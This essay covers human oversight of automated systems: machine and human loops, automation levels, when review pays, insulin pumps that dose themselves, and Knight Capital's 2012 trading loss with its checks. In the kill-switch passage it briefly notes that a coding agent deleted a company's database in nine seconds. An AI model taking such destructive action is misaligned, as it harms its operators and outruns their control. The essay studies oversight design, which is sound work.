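# Human-in-the-loop oversight: which decisions automated systems can make alone and which need a person

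## Feedback loops and the roles people play in them

Human oversight of automated systems is how people approve, watch, limit and correct what machines do. Engineers studied this in chemical plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles long before software could renew a prescription or propose a military target, and writers on AI still build on that work. In each setting, someone has to choose which decisions the machine makes alone and which need a person.

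In home heating, for example, a thermostat measures the room's temperature, turns on the heat when the reading drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and turns it off once the room is warm. It can do this all winter without anyone's help. The family decides what temperature it can afford, and may change the setting to 66 after seeing the monthly gas bill, or to 70 if someone is cold in the evenings. The thermostat's readings are of little use for that decision, because they describe only the room and the decision depends on money and comfort.

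The thermostat runs a machine loop, in which a system acts, measures the result and corrects itself without a person. The family runs a slower human loop, in which people set goals and limits, see how the results affect people, and revise the goals and limits. A machine loop needs a success signal, a measurement of whether the system's action worked. For the thermostat, this is the temperature reading. It may be a passed test for a program that writes software, or a glucose reading for an insulin pump.

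The management scholar Chris Argyris (1991), in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, used older names for this distinction, single-loop and double-loop learning, and also explained it with a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat does single-loop learning. One that could ask "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" and then look for a more economical setting would be doing double-loop learning. Argyris was writing about people, though, and his evidence is a reason not to trust the human loop too readily. He had studied management consultants for 15 years and found them good at solving clients' problems but very bad at questioning their own part in a failure. In one meeting, a manager spent some three hours on his own mistakes and then asked the team for theirs, but the consultants went on blaming the client and their managers.

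*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which covers both loops. To achieve a goal, a system has to repeatedly sense its surroundings, decide what to do next and intervene. Control can also exist at one level and fail at another. A family with a broken boiler can still choose a temperature but cannot reach it. A tenant whose landlord has locked the thermostat at 60 has a working machine loop but no say over its goal.

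### Tasks a machine can practise

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy offers a rule of thumb for which tasks machine loops will take over. He argues that the test in the 1980s was whether a programmer could specify the work step by step, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, developers instead state an objective, and the training process searches for a program that scores well on it. The test now is whether a computer can check the result, because then the network can practise.

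Karpathy says that for a network to practice a task, the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the network can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions, and he expects fast progress there, possibly beyond the best human experts. He expects slower progress in creative work, strategic work, and tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense, because improvement there has to come from imitation or from skills that carry over from other tasks. He gives no data for these predictions.

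His conditions describe training, and a system in use may face quite different ones. A driving program can crash a thousand times in a simulator and start afresh each time, but a crash on a real street can't be undone. Ideal conditions for practice are therefore little guide to how harmless or reversible a machine's errors will be once it is in use.

Software development contains both kinds of loop, which Kief Morris of the consultancy Thoughtworks names in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026). In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software, learn from using it and change the idea. Morris expects people to keep this loop because they are the ones who want what it produces. The "how loop" is the work of building the software, which produces specifications, code and tests along the way. Within it, an outer loop works on a whole feature, a middle loop works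 on smaller pieces, and the innermost loop generates code and tests it.

People run the why loop, and machines can already run the innermost how loop. Either could run the layers in between. Morris describes a stage at which AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a series of steps) propose improvements to their own working rules and score each proposal for risk, cost and benefit. People may then let proposals with certain scores take effect automatically. An organisation therefore chooses where the boundary between the loops lies, and can gradually move it a long way without ever having decided to do so.

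### What a success signal leaves out

A machine loop can work perfectly towards a bad goal. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory meets its target every day, but its owner may go bankrupt on an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The fault is in the target, so no sensor on the production line would show it.

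Success signals also miss harm to people when nobody thought to measure it. Karpathy's list of tasks that a computer can easily score includes the amount of time people spend watching videos. A company can count those minutes exactly without knowing whether the viewers were glad of them afterwards or slept badly. Similarly, Morris says users care about failures such as a program posting confidential data on social media. A program can do this and still pass every test its developers wrote if none of the tests check for it.

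Morris suggests broadening the feedback agents receive to include records of how the software behaves in use, logs of what users do, and commercial results. This helps; a bottle factory that tracked its sales would have stopped sooner. But someone still has to choose the measures, and that choice affects whose harm is detected. Whatever the measures, it is hard to include harm that arrives late, or harm to people who are not customers or who never find out that a machine made the decision.

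### In the loop, on the loop and over the loop

A person can be in, on or over a machine loop. In a bank's payment system, a clerk is in the loop if the system cannot send a payment until the clerk makes or approves the decision. The clerk is on the loop if the system sends payments by itself while the clerk watches and can step in. A person over the loop sets goals and limits and reviews results in bulk, without looking at single actions. For example, a manager might set a ceiling on payments and read a monthly report on thousands of them.

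Writers use these terms inconsistently. Morris says "on the loop" for developers who build and maintain the specifications, quality checks and guidance that steer an agent, which is closer to working over the loop as defined above. He still usefully distinguishes the positions by how developers respond to code they dislike. A developer in the loop corrects the code or tells the agent to, while one working at the higher level changes the instructions and checks that produced it. Morris prefers the higher level, partly because agents write code faster than people can read it, so anyone who insists on inspecting every line becomes a bottleneck.

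Engineers had a finer scale long before this. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors, set out ten levels of automation. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in the form that most later work uses. The right-hand column below shows roughly how the levels correspond to the three positions.

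| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Leaves the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop, if there is still time to step in |
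| 8–10 | Acts, and informs the person only on request, only if the computer selects to, or never | Over the loop at most |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also pointed out that a system's level of automation can differ across four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For example, a hospital program might read scans on its own and leave every choice of treatment to a doctor.

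The scale is of limited use for oversight because it records only what a person is permitted to do about a single decision. A clerk who approves 400 payments an hour without reading them is at level 5, the same as a clerk who studies each one. The scale also leaves out the manager with the monthly report, who may have more influence on the outcome than either clerk.

### The work that automation leaves to people

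Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, explains why a person with full authority over a machine may still be unable to use that authority well. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch for trouble and take over when it comes. The operator must then handle the hardest moments of the job without most of the practice that would prepare them.

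She argues that physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching screens may have lost that skill by the day of the failure, and may set the process swinging around its target instead of steadying it. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people readily recall only what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to do this. Something has probably gone wrong already, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

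Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When the computer makes decisions faster and uses more factors than a person could, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable.

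The vigilance experiments tested how well people notice rare signals on a quiet display, so their results may not apply to a doctor with a full list of patients. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience from their normal work. She recommended a short period of manual control in each shift (or simulator practice if that isn't possible), alarms for anything rare and urgent, and automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest spending on training.

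Two later terms describe how review can fail even when the reviewer is awake and competent. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and it can spoil a single decision. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that builds up over a shift as a person approves many similar requests. Employers can make both worse. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

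### When a review pays for itself

Whether to put a person in the loop is partly a matter of cost, and a line of arithmetic makes the trade visible. The test is only an illustration and comes from none of the works discussed here. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, c the catch rate (the share of the machine's harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops), L the loss avoided when the reviewer stops one, and r the full cost of a review. Reviewing every action pays when

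p × c × L > r.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $10,000, and each review costs $1. Reviewing 1,000 actions costs $1,000 and gives the reviewer one chance to prevent a $10,000 loss. Review breaks even if the reviewer catches one in ten harmful actions. The break-even catch rate is r / (p × L) = 1 / (0.001 × 10,000), or 10%, where r is the cost of a review, p is the share of actions that are harmful, and L is the loss from each harmful action.

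That standard rises quickly as the machine improves, even if it looks easy to meet at first. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the break-even catch rate is 100%, which no real reviewer reaches. By Bainbridge's argument, the actual catch rate is likely to fall at the same time, because reviewers see fewer harmful actions and their attention drifts. A reviewer who was well worth the money in the first year may be worth very little in the third, even though the job is the same. Researchers have measured catch rates among programmers who approve an agent's commands and doctors who check an AI's diagnosis, so c can be estimated from evidence.

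The cost of a review includes the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a fuller criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It accounts for the misses and false alarms of each, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and how likely a failure is in the first place. If the reviewer in the example wrongly stops one harmless action in 100, at $50 each, these false alarms add about 50 cents to the average cost of a review and raise the break-even catch rate from 10% to 15%.

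Reviewing every action is seldom the best use of a person's time. A system can instead escalate cases, which means stopping and passing them to a person when it is unsure or not permitted to decide. Suppose it escalates 1% of its actions, these include half of all the harmful ones, and one escalated action in 20 is harmful. Reviewing the escalated actions is then worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than 0.2% of the harmful ones. For the other 99% of actions, the reviewer would have to catch about 20%. This gain depends entirely on the system being unsure when it is likely to be wrong, because errors it makes confidently never reach the reviewer.

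The inequality does not determine whose loss L measures. A company that counts only its own losses will find that reviews are not worth their cost in many cases where they would be worth it for the customer. The inequality also does not determine how to treat harm that money cannot make good. An average over many actions is a reasonable guide when losses are small and frequent, but a poor one when a single error can kill someone.

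All of this also assumes the reviewer has time. Wiener compared the problem to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can see the danger and stop. He thought a chief source of danger was that people and machines work on different time scales. A person with a stop button still needs information to know when to press it, and that information may come too late if the machine takes in data faster than people can follow.

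This gives the test a time condition. If harm is complete before a person can notice, understand and act, the catch rate of someone on the loop is zero, however skilled that person is. Only prior approval or an advance limit can then help. Prior approval works when the action can wait. An advance limit is a rule that stops the system automatically, such as a maximum dose or a maximum loss. Bainbridge reached much the same view of industrial plants. For failures that develop within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she held that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A system with an advance limit still depends on people, because someone has to choose the right limit before the machine starts.

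### How current frameworks draw the line

Companies now have frameworks to help them make these choices. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, published in June 2026 by MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, sorts business decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how bad a wrong decision would be and how hard it would be to reverse). Its main example is the telecommunications company One New Zealand, which had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026.

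When ambiguity and risk are both low, MIT CISR advises companies to automate, with a human process owner watching for patterns. At One New Zealand, a phone company, an agent turns marketers' requests into lists of customers. When ambiguity is low but risk is high, people should set guardrails and handle exceptions. One New Zealand lets agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, under the rule that they must never get a price wrong. When ambiguity is high but risk is low, as with ideas for an advertising campaign, companies can run experiments that people supervise. When both are high, as in deciding how to manage power use across the phone network, people should lead and AI should supply analysis.

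MIT CISR's most useful point is that high risk does not by itself call for a person in the loop. If the right answer is clear and a rule can enforce it, MIT CISR would often let the machine act, reasoning that a human reply to every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. The definition of risk is weaker. It covers financial, operational and reputational harm to the company, so a customer's loss may count only through its effect on the company's reputation. The matrix also leaves out how quickly an error causes harm. Work can move between its categories over time, too. One New Zealand's marketing teams began by asking agents for content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from end to end, which MIT CISR acknowledges moves the work from low risk to high.

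Gaube and colleagues start from the people who oversee AI, and their framework places a task layer, made up of the AI system and any users, inside an oversight layer whose members monitor the task, assess risks, decide and intervene. The oversight layer has at least three parts. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient provides real-time oversight. A developer who tracks the system's accuracy across many patients and retrains it provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining provides compliance oversight. One person can hold more than one role, and an overseer who cannot fix a problem can pass it to another layer.

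Gaube and colleagues also list what an overseer needs. The relevant information has to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is workable under the circumstances. The list is useful for checking an official "human in the loop", a role the law sometimes requires, because a person who lacks any of these will stop very little. For systems made of many interacting AI agents, Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible.

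Both frameworks are proposals. Neither MIT CISR nor Gaube and colleagues compared organisations that follow their advice with others that do not, so their work cannot establish how much harm either framework prevents. MIT CISR drew on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and its account of One New Zealand relies partly on material that the company approved. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tested whether it was workable by filling it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people each had formal responsibility but that neither might feel responsible.

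### Four questions to put to each case

Evidence of that sort has to come from particular systems in use, and four questions make it possible to compare systems as different as an insulin pump and a welfare office. The first is how soon and how clearly an error shows. A machine loop can correct itself when the signal is fast and unmistakable, but someone has to look for errors that take months to surface. The second is who bears the error. If it falls on people outside the organisation that runs the machine, the success signal may never reflect it, and the organisation has less reason to pay for a review. The third is whether anyone can undo the error. The time condition matters most when an error can't be reversed, as with a wrong air strike rather than a wrong refund. The fourth is what a person at that point can see that the machine cannot. A reviewer who gets the same data as the machine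 and less time to read it has little to add, but one who can examine the patient or telephone the customer may catch an error that appears nowhere in the data.

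## Insulin pumps that set their own dose

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar). People with the condition must take insulin for life. Too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, while too much can make someone pass out within hours, or die.

An automated insulin delivery system does much of the dosing for the person wearing it. It has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump that delivers insulin through a small tube, and a program on the pump or a phone that sets the dose. Its errors usually show within an hour or two, and they affect the wearer.

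### One cycle and a day's worth of them

Suppose the wearer is asleep at 3 a.m. and the sensor reads 170 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), against a target of 110. The program predicts where glucose is heading from recent readings and the amount of delivered insulin that has yet to act. If the predicted level stays high, the program increases the flow of insulin a little. If the predicted level is too low, it reduces or stops the flow. It recalculates when the next reading arrives, about five minutes later. It can make up for a small overdose by giving less afterwards, but it can't remove insulin that is already under the skin.

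A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes takes 288 a day. Some systems adjust the dose less often. *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature within CamAPS FX*, from the diabetes news service Close Concerns, reports that CamAPS FX, a phone app that controls a pump, adjusts the dose every eight to 12 minutes. That is 120 to 180 decisions a day. If the wearer took a minute to approve each one, it would take two to three hours a day, and 40 to 60 of the requests would come during eight hours of sleep. The wearer would have little to add to most of them anyway, because the wearer and the system would be working from the same sensor reading.

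### Two ways to calculate a dose

Many systems use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which engineers also use to hold ovens and chemical tanks at a set temperature. In its simplest form the formula is

u(t) = b + Kp × e(t) + Ki × ∫e(t)dt + Kd × de(t)/dt.

Here u is the rate of insulin delivery, b is a baseline rate, and e is the gap between measured glucose and the target. The proportional term responds to the current gap. The integral term adds up past gaps, so it grows while glucose stays high. The derivative term responds to how fast glucose is rising or falling. The three K values set the weight of each term.

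The same glucose reading can lead to very different doses, depending on how fast glucose is rising or falling. If the target is 100 mg/dL and the reading is 160, a pump with K values invented for this example might add 0.6 extra units of insulin an hour for the gap of 60, and another 0.2 for the past readings. If glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute, the derivative term might add 0.6, making 1.4 extra units an hour. If glucose is falling at that speed, the same term subtracts 0.6, leaving 0.2.

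Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of how the wearer's glucose responds to insulin. The program tests possible sequences of doses in the model, compares the resulting glucose paths, and picks the sequence that keeps glucose closest to the target without letting it go too low. It delivers only the first dose in that sequence, then recalculates when new readings arrive. Roman Hovorka, who heads the company behind CamAPS, explained in NIHR Cambridge BRC's *Artificial pancreas proves ‘life-changing’ for very young children with type 1 diabetes* (2022) that the app also learns how much insulin a child needs and how this changes over the day.

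### A person and a program with the same readings

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) reported an unusually direct comparison between a person's dosing and a program's, though the trial is now several product generations old. It followed 168 people aged 14 to 71 at home for six months, all with a glucose sensor and a pump. For 112 people, a program called Control-IQ adjusted the insulin between meals and gave extra doses when glucose was high. The other 56 could see their readings but made most of the decisions themselves.

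The main measure was time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other, a gain of about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 also fell slightly, so the gain did not come from allowing more lows. The advantage was greatest near the end of the night. At 5 a.m. the median time in range was 89% with the program and 62% without it, as one would expect if the program helps mainly by adjusting insulin while people sleep.

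A software error found during the trial in March 2019 could stop insulin for several hours, or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. The investigators suspended automatic control for 33 people, for up to four weeks, until an update was ready. Nobody was seriously harmed. A fault like this is easier to find for someone who can compare many people's records, because a wearer with high glucose one afternoon might assume lunch was the cause.

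Later data from ordinary use are consistent with this. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, more than 9,000 people gained over 10 percentage points of time in range and kept the gain for a year. However, the analysis includes only people who used the system continuously for 12 months, so it leaves out those who stopped.

### Why meals are hard

The pump can detect a meal only when glucose rises, which is late because insulin given under the skin can take an hour or more to reach its full effect. In a hybrid closed-loop system, such as the one Brown and colleagues tested, the wearer therefore announces each meal by entering an estimate of its carbohydrates, and the pump gives a large dose before the wearer starts eating. Only a person has this information in advance, and people often forget to enter it or get it wrong.

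Engineers have tried to make the program detect meals instead. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of such methods, many of them run only on simulated patients. The median method caught 88% of meals, and about 7% of its detections were false. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. A false detection is dangerous because the pump may give insulin for food the patient hasn't eaten. Making the program wait for stronger evidence reduces these mistakes but delays the insulin for real meals even further.

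*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) measured how glucose changes when pump users don't announce their breakfast. Twenty adolescents in Sicily ate small test meals at home, each with about 30 grams of carbohydrate. They announced six of the meals and left six unannounced. Two hours after eating, glucose was on average 31 mg/dL above its starting level for announced meals and 72 mg/dL above it for unannounced ones, which had a peak of about 226 mg/dL. After four hours, it was almost back to its starting level in both cases. Dosing for announced meals carries its own risk, since those meals led to slightly more time below 70 mg/dL (2.5% against 0.4%).

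Half the adolescents used a pump with PID control and half used one with model predictive control. After unannounced meals, blood glucose rose by an average of 56 mg/dL with PID and 87 mg/dL with model predictive control. The adolescents kept the pumps they already had, and the pumps used different sensors, so this isn't good evidence that PID is better in general.

### Leaving meals to the machine

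Several trials have tested longer periods without meal announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes Pancreas4ALL, a camp study in which 16 adolescents spent three days in each of three modes. They entered carbohydrates in one, gave only a rough description of the meal in another, and announced nothing in the third. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three, and no serious harm occurred.

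Longer studies found slightly worse glucose control when people stopped announcing meals. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, by Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, describes the CLOSE-IT trial, in which adults announced meals for 12 weeks and were then randomly assigned to continue or stop. Lal and colleagues report preliminary results in which time in range was 66% for those who stopped and 69% for those who continued. The drop was larger among 24 adults who tried MiniMed Vivera, a new Medtronic program. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that their time in range was 82.3% over three weeks with every meal announced and 73.8% over three weeks with none, a difference of about two hours a day.

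These adults already managed their diabetes very well. Perfect announcement is the wrong comparison for a teenager who often skips doses. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (Kadiyala, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 24 adolescents with poorly controlled glucose. A system that needed no announcements kept their glucose in range 45% of the time, compared with 32% on their usual pumps. That is still far below the adults' result, but the adolescents gained about three hours a day in range and no longer had to count anything.

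The approach may also suit people whose insulin needs are hard to predict. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* (Boughton, Tripyla and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in 26 adults on dialysis for kidney failure. They had type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Each spent 20 days on the automated system and 20 on their usual insulin, in random order. Their glucose stayed within a narrower range, about 100 to 180 mg/dL, for 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% without it. Time in range with the system rose from 36% on the first day to over 60% by the end, as the program adapted. One person had a severe low during the automated period, when the system had been off for more than a day. The usual treatment was not optimised for the trial, which may have made the system's benefit look larger, and Hovorka co-wrote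 the paper.

Trials this small can detect a large change in average glucose but can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in every 1,000 days of use. The camp study covered only 48 person-days without any announcement, which gives about a 5% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The dialysis trial covered about 520 days on the system, which gives a 40% chance. The trial by Brown and colleagues covered about 20,000 days, enough to expect about 20 cases. Short trials also end long before damage to the eyes or kidneys could show, and their participants get help that other users may not, such as the study team managing the devices in the dialysis trial.

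These gaps matter more now that such systems are on sale. mylife Diabetes Care began the general launch of CamAPS Liberty, a mode of the CamAPS app that needs no routine meal doses, in September 2026, after almost 1,200 people had tried it. If they all used it every day, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 days of use would happen more than once a day on average. *CamAPS Liberty* (Hillis, 2026) reports that nobody has studied the mode in pregnancy or in children under 13, and that the maker does not recommend it in either case.

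### The work that stays with people, and the limits set in advance

Even without meal announcements, wearers have to tell some systems about exercise, which can lower glucose quickly. The adolescents Kadiyala and colleagues interviewed had an "Ease Off" button for this, but they more often used "Boost", a button for when glucose stayed high. Doctors and nurses choose the device and its starting settings with the wearer. CamAPS needs only body weight and total daily insulin, while other systems need a baseline rate and an estimate of how far one unit lowers glucose.

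People must also deal with broken equipment. If the tube is blocked or has come out, the program detects rising glucose and increases the dose, but the insulin never reaches the body. Without insulin, acids can build up in the blood and become life-threatening within a day. Someone has to check the tube, change it and perhaps inject insulin by hand. If the sensor fails, the program has no glucose readings to act on. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, expects clinicians to go on teaching people to recognise a failed infusion site even when the system handles every meal.

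Bainbridge worried about this sort of takeover, and the interviews slightly support her concern. When the trial ended and the adolescents went back to their old pumps, some took up to two weeks to readjust, and many forgot to dose for meals.

A sleeping wearer cannot veto a dose in time, so much of the protection has to come from limits set in advance. Devices cap the rate at which the program can deliver insulin, and many reduce or stop delivery when they predict low glucose. CamAPS accepts glucose targets only between 80 and 198 mg/dL. When sensor data are missing for too long, systems typically stop adjusting the dose and return to a preset rate or to manual control. An alarm for dangerously low glucose sounds regardless of what the program is doing, and a couple of the adolescents complained that they could not turn it off. A limit can also be too strict. Clinicians who use the twiist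 system told Bellini that raising its maximum baseline rate let it correct high glucose faster.

### Choosing the target

The program works towards a glucose target that a person has chosen, and the right target depends on the patient's circumstances. In *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy*, a trial of 91 women, researchers used a range of 63 to 140 mg/dL, much tighter than the usual one. Boughton and colleagues were more cautious with their dialysis patients, setting a median target of about 131 mg/dL because low blood sugar would be especially dangerous for them. Patients in the trial with lower targets had no more lows than the others, so the researchers concluded that such caution may not be necessary.

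Wearers don't always want the tightest glucose control available. The Vivera program allowed a target of 90, but most participants stayed at 100 and a few went higher. Glucose readings also don't measure much of what people care about. Some of the adolescents ate less healthily once the pump handled their meals. They also felt freer and worried less, although questionnaires showed no significant change in distress. Isaacs describes a consensus framework, published in October 2026, that gives quality of life and glucose equal weight in judging fully automated systems.

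Insulin pumps show that a machine can act alone on a risk that can kill. This works because, unlike a system that renews prescriptions, the pump gets a reading every few minutes of something very close to the harm itself, the wearer's glucose level. Those readings are less closely tied to damage that takes decades. A lower glucose target may protect a 30-year-old's eyesight in later life but cause more alarms and broken sleep now, and the wearer has to decide, with a doctor's advice, whether that is worth it.

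## Automated stock trading and its limits

A program that trades shares can learn within a fraction of a second whether an order has gone through, far sooner than an insulin pump can detect the effect of a dose. The trading program's mistakes can also grow much faster. On 1 August 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, spent 45 minutes making trades it didn't want and lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

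### What went wrong at Knight

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight was updating SMARS for a new trading scheme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

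Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it on after that, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One technician missed the last of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

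Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, SMARS sent out millions of smaller ones, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion more stock than it owned, which it would have to buy back.

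Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. They looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

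### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, though the final loss also depended on the prices it got when it unwound its positions. The SEC does not say when Knight's staff found the cause, but they were still looking for it while the orders went out. At the average rate, a team that found and fixed the fault in ten minutes would still have lost about $100 million.

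The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. At that average rate, an automatic stop at the limit would have come after about one second.

By 9:30, Knight's staff were in the situation the time condition describes, because the system was doing harm faster than they could understand it. They had had plenty of time before that. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for reading the emails could have prevented the whole event. Having a technician compare the eight servers before the market opened would have helped far more than having a room of experts respond afterward.

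SMARS quickly received confirmation that each small order it sent to an exchange had found a buyer or seller, but this did not show whether the customer's order was already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. It did cap how far an order's price could be from the market price, but that does little to stop a program from buying too many shares at a normal price.

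Knight had received a warning the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved but did not broadly review its safeguards against mistaken orders. This fits what Argyris called single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects an error without questioning the policies behind it.

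### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had already introduced a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must have automatic controls that block any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size is clearly wrong. For example, if a customer has a limit of $1 million and $900,000 of orders outstanding, the system should refuse another order for $200,000.

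The rule does not set a dollar limit, so each broker chooses its own limits, reviews them regularly, and has its chief executive certify every year that the controls comply. People therefore supervise the automated system instead of approving each trade. Knight's review was poor because the compliance department listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

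A kill switch, a cruder protection, cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Many exchanges offer one to their members, and the European Union has required algorithmic trading firms to have one since 2018. It cannot reverse completed trades. Someone must also be willing to use it, and at Knight that would have meant cutting off a system that handled about 1% of all US share trading, including genuine customer orders. The SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Even a decisive person would be too slow to stop some failures, such as a coding agent's deletion of a company's database in nine seconds.

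### Halts for one stock or for the whole market

Exchanges have their own limits, which work even if a broker's controls fail. Price bands stop trades in a single stock at prices too far from its recent average. Market-wide halts stop trading in all US stocks when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls too far below its previous close. The main thresholds now in force are these:

| Limit | Threshold | What happens |
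|---|---|---|
| Price band, larger stocks above $3 | 5% above or below the average price of the past five minutes | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays stuck at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Price band, most other stocks above $3 | 10% above or below the same average | The same |
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 down 7%, then 13% | A 15-minute halt each time, if before 3:25 p.m. |
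| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading ends for the day |

If a large company's shares have averaged $50, they can normally trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. These price bands are wider for cheaper stocks, and for larger companies' stocks they double in the last 25 minutes of the day. If the S&P 500 closed at 6,000 the day before, trading across the market halts when the index falls to 5,580 and again at 5,220, and ends for the day at 4,800.

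Regulators adopted these bands, and lowered the market-wide thresholds, after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), begins with an investment firm selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500. The firm's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, disputed how much this order had mattered.

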